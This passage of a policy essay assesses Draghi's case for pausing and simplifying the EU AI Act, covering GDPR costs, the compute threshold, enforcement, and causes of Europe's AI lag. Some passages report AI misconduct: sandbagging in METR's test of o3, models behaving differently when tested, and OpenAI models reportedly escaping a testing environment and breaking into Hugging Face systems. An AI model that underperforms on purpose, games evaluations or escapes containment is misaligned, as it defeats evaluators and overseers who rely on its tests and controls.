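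Bieker and Nolan are more persuasive on data protection, where the Commission's proposals of November 2025 moved towards what Draghi had asked for. The proposals would treat data from which a company has removed names and other identifiers as personal only for those who can work out whom it describes. They would also confirm that developers may rely on their own "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training AI on personal data, and would allow some use of sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation. Amnesty adds that developers would have to remove such data from their systems only if this did not take "disproportionate efforts", a phrase the proposals do not define.

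These changes affect what companies may do with people's information, so "simplification" is a poor name for them. Draghi would reply that privacy protection is expensive, since the research he cited estimates that it raises the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones. That figure may be right, but it measures only the cost to companies and doesn't measure what privacy is worth to the people described in the data.

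### What the compute threshold is for

Few AI safety advocates answered Draghi directly. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cited him in agreement. *Silicon dreams, European realities*, its announcement of a panel discussion, opens with his warning that Europe could become totally dependent on foreign AI models. The think tank has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its policy recommendations include research on AI safety as well as unified capital markets and more computing infrastructure. Draghi also wants the last two, so his call for public investment does not conflict with a concern for safety.

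The others may have stayed silent because the pause he requested did not affect the rules they care about most, those for general-purpose models, and because they had already made their general case. Four months before the speech, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) published *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, whose title states their argument. Risto Uuk is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Sten Tamkivi is a partner at Plural, a venture fund that invests in the kind of young company Draghi wants to help.

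Draghi's 2024 report presented the compute threshold as a burden. The threshold helps with safety because developers can estimate the computation before a training run is over, when nobody can yet test the finished model. Crossing it obliges the developer to find out whether the model is dangerous, but does not prove that it is.

In 2025 Draghi said authorities should judge models by their real-world capabilities. A good capability test provides better evidence of danger than the amount of computation used to train a model, but such tests can fail. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explains that outside evaluators can usually only send a model questions and read its answers, without examining its internal workings. The evaluation organisation METR warned that its preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust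 to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A model's behaviour does not affect the measure of its training computation, although its developer could misreport the figure.

It therefore makes sense to use computation to decide which models need close examination, and capabilities to decide what to do about them. The Act allows this, since a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model below it under the stricter duties. The Commission's power partly answers Meta's objection about efficient models, though the EU will still need to revise the threshold periodically.

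### Enforcement after the harm

Safety advocates have a stronger objection to Draghi's preference for ex post enforcement. The main argument is in Uuk's feedback to the Commission on enforcement procedure, which does not mention Draghi. Uuk argues that a fault in a general-purpose model can spread quickly to the companies that build products on it and to their users, while investigating a complex model takes a long time. Uuk therefore wants the Commission to be able to order interim measures throughout an investigation, including against models already on the market.

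This matters more when the harm cannot be undone. If a faulty program overcharges customers, an authority can order refunds that undo most of the damage. If a model helps attackers shut down a hospital's computers, patients may die, and no later penalty can reverse that. The Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), and the damage could be far greater. The objection also applies to some of the systems whose duties Draghi wanted to pause, since he named critical infrastructure and health among them.

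Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, answer the wider case for deregulation with the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, rules are easy to change but nobody can foresee all the risks. Once the risks are obvious, people and institutions depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Draghi's request for a pause relies on the difficulty of foreseeing risks, while the objection to ex post enforcement relies on the difficulty of changing an established technology. An adaptable law is one response to the dilemma, so Schrepel's proposal in *The Regulatory Review* to build monitoring into the Act deserves attention from both sides.

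Eguiluz and colleagues' historical examples are more mixed than they suggest. The United States required rigorous clinical trials of new medicines only after the drug thalidomide had caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. Lawmakers did learn from demonstrated harm, but the harm was terrible, and they responded with a stricter ex ante rule. In another example, a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. The ruling shows that people have some legal protection without the AI Act, as supporters of a delay can point out, but it came after the government had used the system disproportionately against low-income communities.

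Ex post enforcement also needs a way for victims to get redress. Bieker and Nolan recount on Verfassungsblog that in early 2025 the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to harmonise AI liability law. The EU's revised product liability law covers software, but it compensates injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination. If the EU postpones the duties that apply before sale and also drops part of the law that would apply after harm, people have less protection at both stages. Anyone who wants to move from ex ante to ex post rules should want stronger liability, but Draghi's speech did not mention liability.

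Some in industry believe that developers already have enough reason to be careful. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in September 2026 that competition gives AI companies an incentive to build safely. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less so for harm to people who are not customers.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising New York Times reporting, the Act's application was unclear because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Neither side had dwelt on this gap. Draghi's supporters could say that a large rulebook had not prevented the attack. But a policy of waiting for harm from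 released products would not have covered it either, and for safety advocates the obvious remedy is to extend the Act to dangerous testing.

### The Commission's position in autumn 2026

In her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, exactly a year after Draghi's speech, von der Leyen warned about AI agents escaping their environments and about models that improve themselves. She promised to bring leading AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier". The phrase comes from an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had urged competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Stanciuc noted that she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

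In her 2026 State of the Union address, Von der Leyen called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026). She also credited "the logic of the Draghi and Letta reports" for her economic programme and promised a pact against gold-plating (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). (Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, wrote a 2024 report on the single market.) Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares and Jahangir that it was ironic to praise guardrails after working with the technology industry to deregulate. The two positions can be reconciled, since the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the dates for general-purpose models. That will not satisfy rights groups, because the EU postponed the protections they care about most.

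Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act more directly. At a conference that autumn, according to Uuk, she argued that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust innovation depends on, and she called the Act a strong basis for dealing with AI agents. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that on 9 October she called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. The exemption for testing makes that claim hard to accept without qualification.

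Enforcement was the weak point, much as EDRi had argued about digital law in general. The Commission's AI Office could not investigate or fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and its safety unit had about 40 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission had neglected liability. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules.

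By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter to EU leaders, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report about their own models, including how much computation they use.

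## Whether rules or other causes explain Europe's lag in AI

People who defend the AI Act to protect rights or safety would keep much of it even if it slowed the economy. How far digital rules hold back European AI is a separate question, and it is hard to answer partly because "lag" covers two problems. European companies build few of the world's leading AI models, and many use little AI in their own work. A shortage of risk capital can stop a laboratory from training a model, but it hardly explains why a furniture maker in Romania does not use one.

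### Bradford's alternative explanation

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the worldwide influence of EU rules. A month after Draghi's report appeared, Bradford argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that strict European rules and lax American ones do not explain the technology gap. Bradford responded to the report in a shorter version for the website ProMarket and named five other causes.

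European start-ups must expand across countries with different languages, cultures and laws, whereas Amazon began as a bookseller with huge home demand for books in English. They can usually raise seed money but struggle in later rounds, partly because American pension funds and universities have been freer to invest in risky companies. Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from ambitious ventures. The United States attracts more foreign talent, and 55 percent of its billion-dollar companies have an immigrant founder. European firms also find it harder to dismiss staff, which makes start-ups cautious about generous pay. Several EU countries recognise non-compete clauses, which California does not enforce.

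Most of these causes are also matters of law, including bankruptcy codes, visa rules and employment law, so Bradford is in effect arguing that critics blame the wrong rules. Draghi would accept much of her argument, since his report also covers fragmentation and capital. They disagree about whether digital rules belong high on the list, but less than her title suggests. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, she acknowledges that digital regulation sometimes impedes innovation and that her list of causes is incomplete.

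The ProMarket article does not estimate how much each cause contributes, and some of its evidence is thin. For example, it gives a figure for immigrant founders but no European equivalent. But one of Bradford's figures supports her argument more strongly than she acknowledges. In January 2024, 14 of the world's 100 most valuable start-ups were European, and six of those were British. The United Kingdom applied the GDPR as an EU member and kept a near copy of it after leaving. If data protection were the main obstacle, the United Kingdom should not have almost as many of these companies as the rest of Europe combined. The numbers are small, but they suggest that capital, language or talent matters more.

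### Investment and the state

In *The EU's Draghi agenda isn't ambitious enough*, the innovation economists Mariana Mazzucato and Bengt-Åke Lundvall argue that Draghi's call for less regulation is misguided and that well-designed regulation can stimulate innovation. They give no example, but Bradford cites a feature that Apple launched in response to the GDPR, which lets users stop apps from tracking them. Apple profited because it kept access to data that its rivals lost. The example shows that a privacy rule can prompt a new product, but the company that benefited was a large American one, so it is little evidence that such rules help European start-ups.

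Mazzucato and Lundvall's more useful criticism is that Draghi says little about building the public-sector skills his reforms would need. The AI Act illustrates the problem, with its late standards and unfinished national authorities. Companies spend less on meeting the same duty when a competent official can explain it, so some of what they call regulatory burden is poor administration. Mazzucato and Lundvall do not propose lighter regulation, however. They would give American technology giants one or two years to form joint ventures with European partners, who would gradually take control of the service and its data.

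Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe argues in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) that a fragmented market, a lack of risk-tolerant venture capital and dependence on foreign cloud companies hinder European AI "far more than regulations do". She attributes American and Chinese dominance to aggressive state-backed investment, access to computing power and smoother cooperation between government and business, rather than to looser rules.

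The emphasis on state money is doubtful in the case of the United States. According to *The future of European competitiveness*, European governments spend about as much on research and innovation as the American government does, as a share of GDP. The large shortfall is in company spending, which was €270 billion lower in the EU than in the United States in 2021. The US government does back riskier projects. DARPA, its defence research agency, had a budget of $4.1 billion, while the EU's main instrument for radically new technologies had €256 million for 2024.

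Csernatoni also concedes, in Draghi's favour, that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors before they have developed an idea. If she is right, regulation indirectly causes some of the lack of investment, so the two are not fully separate explanations for Europe's lag. Lobbyists who describe the AI Act as ruinous may then be deterring some of the investors they want to attract.

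### When the gap opened

Draghi's own productivity figures weaken the case for blaming the GDPR or the AI Act. EU labour productivity rose from 22 percent of the American level in 1945 to 95 percent in 1995, and has since fallen below 80 percent. Draghi dates the divergence to the mid-1990s, before either law existed, and attributes it mainly to Europe's failure to exploit the internet. Excluding the main information and communication technology sectors, productivity grew at similar rates between 2000 and 2019, by 0.8 percent a year in the United States and 0.6 percent in the EU.

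The GDPR did not apply until 2018, and the first rules of the AI Act not until 2025. Companies and investors may react to rules in advance, but the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012 and the AI Act in 2021, so anticipation could bring an effect forward by a few years, not two decades. The 1995 data protection directive fits the timing better, but countries had until 1998 to apply it.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared cloud use in the EU and the United States and found little sign that European firms had changed their data storage before the GDPR applied. It cites a survey in which only 10 percent of firms expected to comply by the deadline. Investors may look further ahead than managers of company servers, so these findings do not rule out an effect on funding before the GDPR applied.

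The dates are less conclusive for AI itself. The report says that the United States has developed around 70 percent of foundational AI models since 2017, and the GDPR has applied for most of that period. Digital rules could therefore have added to Europe's weakness in AI, even though its weakness in technology began before them. By then, however, the American companies with the money to build large models were already huge.

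### Capital and the fragmented market

American companies receive 61 percent of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent, according to Draghi's 2024 report. The European Commission's more recent *Funding the AI Economy* reports that AI received 34 percent of American venture capital between 2020 and 2025, or roughly €450 billion of €1.33 trillion. AI's share of European venture capital has risen to 27 percent, but the total is much smaller.

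These figures do not show that a lack of money is the original problem. Draghi's report says the causality is "likely more complex", because low funding partly reflects low demand for it. A start-up that cannot easily expand across 27 countries has weaker prospects and needs less money. Of the 147 start-ups founded in the EU between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Scaling needs scale* similarly argues that Europe lacks capital for growing companies, but that fragmentation and aversion to risk limit both the supply of money and the opportunities to use it.

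The EU market is fragmented partly because rules differ between countries. Laws can't remove language barriers, but governments could align their company law, tax procedures and licensing. Reuters' *EU firms coping well with US tariffs, face obstacles within bloc* (2026) describes a European Investment Bank survey in which companies said they had trouble selling inside the EU because of fragmented rules. Draghi's supporters can fairly cite the survey as evidence that regulation limits growth.

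A common European law can replace 27 national ones, so differences between national laws are weaker evidence against the AI Act. A representative of SAP, the German software company, said in an interview for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) that if Europe must regulate AI, "it's easier for us to comply with one act than 27". That advantage shrinks when governments add requirements or interpret the law differently, so Draghi's complaint about gold-plating is stronger than his complaint about the number of EU laws. More public investment could compensate for some of the missing private capital, but several governments oppose the common borrowing Draghi wanted to use to help fund it.

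### Energy prices

In 2024 Draghi reported that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and four to five times as much for natural gas. By his September 2025 speech, gas cost nearly four times as much and industrial power more than twice as much. Draghi added that electricity accounts for up to 40 percent of a data centre's operating costs, so the price gap matters to anyone who builds one.

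Bertin Martens, an economist at Bruegel, doubts that energy explains why European cloud companies are so small. In *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), he points out that American companies pay the same electricity and property costs when they build data centres in the EU. Yet three of them hold over 65 percent of the European cloud market, while the largest European operator has 2 percent. Martens thinks European providers are held back mainly because they offer a poor range of software and business services with their computing capacity, a point Draghi eventually concedes in his report.

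This argument is convincing about who wins customers in Europe, but energy still matters because high energy prices can push new data centres to other continents, whoever owns them. They also leave Europe more dependent on computing capacity abroad. However, a French laboratory can rent servers in Texas, so energy explains where computers are located better than it explains which countries have successful AI companies.

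Martens lists high compliance costs among the reasons for Europe's digital weakness and supports simpler, more uniform application of the GDPR. He disagrees mostly with Draghi's emphasis on hardware and public money. He would rather see European companies add their own industrial data to existing open-source models, which takes far less computing power than training a large model.

### The study behind the 20 percent figure

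The footnoted text of Draghi's speech, *One year after the Draghi report*, cites the working paper by Demirer and colleagues for his claim that the GDPR made data about 20 percent more expensive for European firms.

A study of the GDPR's effects used a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021. Its sample of 37,304 companies excluded multinationals, so it could compare European companies fully subject to the GDPR with American companies outside it. The study matched companies by industry and earlier cloud use, then measured how the difference between the two groups changed after the law began to apply. Two years later, European companies stored about 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and used about 15 percent less computing.

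Demirer and colleagues inferred the cost figure from this behaviour, using a model of how companies combine data and computing to calculate what increase in the price of data would explain the change. Their estimate was 20 percent in the version Draghi cited. In the February 2026 revision, it is 22.4 percent on average, with 28.1 percent for software companies and 15.3 percent for manufacturers. Larger companies had smaller increases, which supports Draghi's concern about small firms.

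However, Draghi left out the next sentence of the abstract. According to the earlier version, total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 percent, because data is a small share of most companies' costs. The revised estimates are 0.62 percent for software, 0.16 percent for services and 0.08 percent for manufacturing. The increase still totals €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied.

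The two percentages differ so much because data is only a small part of a company's costs. If data made up 10 percent of a company's costs and became 20 percent more expensive, total costs would rise by 2 percent. The result for software companies implies that data accounts for only about 2 percent of their costs. The share could be much larger for an AI developer that relies heavily on personal data.

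The study covers only variable costs, which grow with the amount of data a company holds, while Draghi's main argument concerns fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer. It does not measure effects on innovation or the value of privacy to the public, and its data end before ChatGPT appeared. One of its four authors works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a large cloud business.

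Draghi could have found better support in the earlier research that Demirer and colleagues summarise. Some of those studies found that the GDPR reduced investment in technology ventures, led developers to withdraw apps and discouraged them from making new ones. Others found that it increased concentration in the advertising industry. These results bear more directly on innovation than the 20 percent figure does. They make it hard to argue that digital rules do no harm, but they do not show that the GDPR caused much of the gap in AI.

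### Building frontier models

The gap is widest among companies that build large models. Draghi said in his speech that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. His footnote cites the April 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which came out too early to cover that whole year, so he probably meant the next edition. A difference this large is hard to dismiss, even though the counts don't measure the models' quality.

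The most obvious causes of Europe's lag in AI are its shortages of start-up funding and computing capacity. Draghi estimated in his 2024 report that the cost of training a frontier model had grown two- to threefold every year for eight years, and could reach $10 billion by the end of the decade. A developer that can spend that much can also afford lawyers to help it comply with regulation.

American developers also have to follow European law when they offer their models in Europe, so Martens's reasoning about electricity applies to regulation too. A rule that binds every seller does not by itself give Americans the advantage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a young American company can grow at home for years before it deals with EU law, while a European one has to comply from its first customer.

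Data rules are the most plausible regulatory obstacle to building models. Martens warns that strict enforcement of copyright and privacy law would make the huge data sets that developers need prohibitively expensive to assemble. Draghi likewise complained of delays caused by uncertainty over public web data. Neither says how many European models were delayed or abandoned for this reason. The high-risk duties that Draghi wanted to pause are a much less likely cause, because they apply to products such as hiring tools, not to the training of general-purpose models. Postponing them may help the makers of those products but will do little to change the count of 40 to three.

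### Using AI

The difference in use is much smaller. The European Investment Bank's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition* (2025) reports that 37 percent of European firms and 36 percent of American ones used generative AI, based on a survey of more than 12,000 firms in the EU and over 800 in the United States. In his speech, Draghi relied on an earlier report from the bank to say that European firms were adopting advanced technologies at a similar pace to American ones, though from a lower base.

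American firms use AI more widely once they adopt it. Finance Connect, reporting on the same survey, says that 81 percent of them apply it in more than two activities, compared with 55 percent in the EU. Firms in the two regions can therefore adopt AI at equal rates but benefit unequally. The equal rates are still difficult to reconcile with the idea that European rules deter most businesses from using AI.

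Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses different questions and a different sample, so its lower figures are not comparable with the bank's. AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to a summary of Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The AI Act did not stop use from growing quickly while companies waited for its main duties to take effect, but nobody knows how fast use would have grown without the Act.

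The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives business adoption rates of 42 percent in Denmark and 5.2 percent in Romania. Both countries are subject to the GDPR and the AI Act, so EU law itself cannot explain the difference, though national additions and enforcement may contribute to it.

Company size also affects AI adoption. AI World calculates from Eurostat data that the gap in adoption between large and small firms grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025. Draghi explains in his 2024 report that large companies can spread the fixed costs of AI over more revenue, and have more data and more skilled managers. He blames the fragmented single market for keeping many European companies small. On this account, national rules slow adoption indirectly, even where no AI law is involved.

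Eurostat also asked companies that had considered AI why they had not adopted it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that 70.31 percent lacked relevant expertise and 53.61 percent were unsure of the legal consequences. Only 17.79 percent thought AI would not be useful. Companies could give several reasons, so these percentages do not measure how much each reason mattered.

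More than half is a large share, and Draghi's critics should not dismiss the legal worries. But the question went only to the roughly 11 percent of companies that had considered AI without adopting it. Most companies had never considered it. Legal uncertainty also differs from strictness. A company may be unsure what a duty in the AI Act means or who pays if an AI system causes damage. Clearer liability rules, of the kind the Commission abandoned in 2025, could reduce the uncertainty about who pays.

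The interviews by Hacker, Kilian and Costas give a better idea of what companies find difficult. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it. In September and October 2025, the researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations, followed by a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people with different backgrounds, so the results show a range of problems but not how common each one is.

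Most participants supported the Act's aims. Empion, which makes recruitment software, had prepared early and said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible". Others were less sure what to do, including Tiplu, a medical software company that did not know who would audit it or which preparations could wait. Interviewees also expected longer development times, sceptical investors and companies that avoid high-risk products altogether. Draghi fears these effects, but Hacker and colleagues recorded them as expectations before the duties applied.

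The most concrete complaints were about duplication. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with existing German banking requirements. Tiplu wanted the body that certifies its medical products to add the AI requirements to its existing checklist, rather than have another auditor assess them separately. The Omnibus has since moved toward this for products with their own safety laws. A single assessment can save a company money without weakening patient safeguards, provided the assessor still checks everything the AI Act requires.
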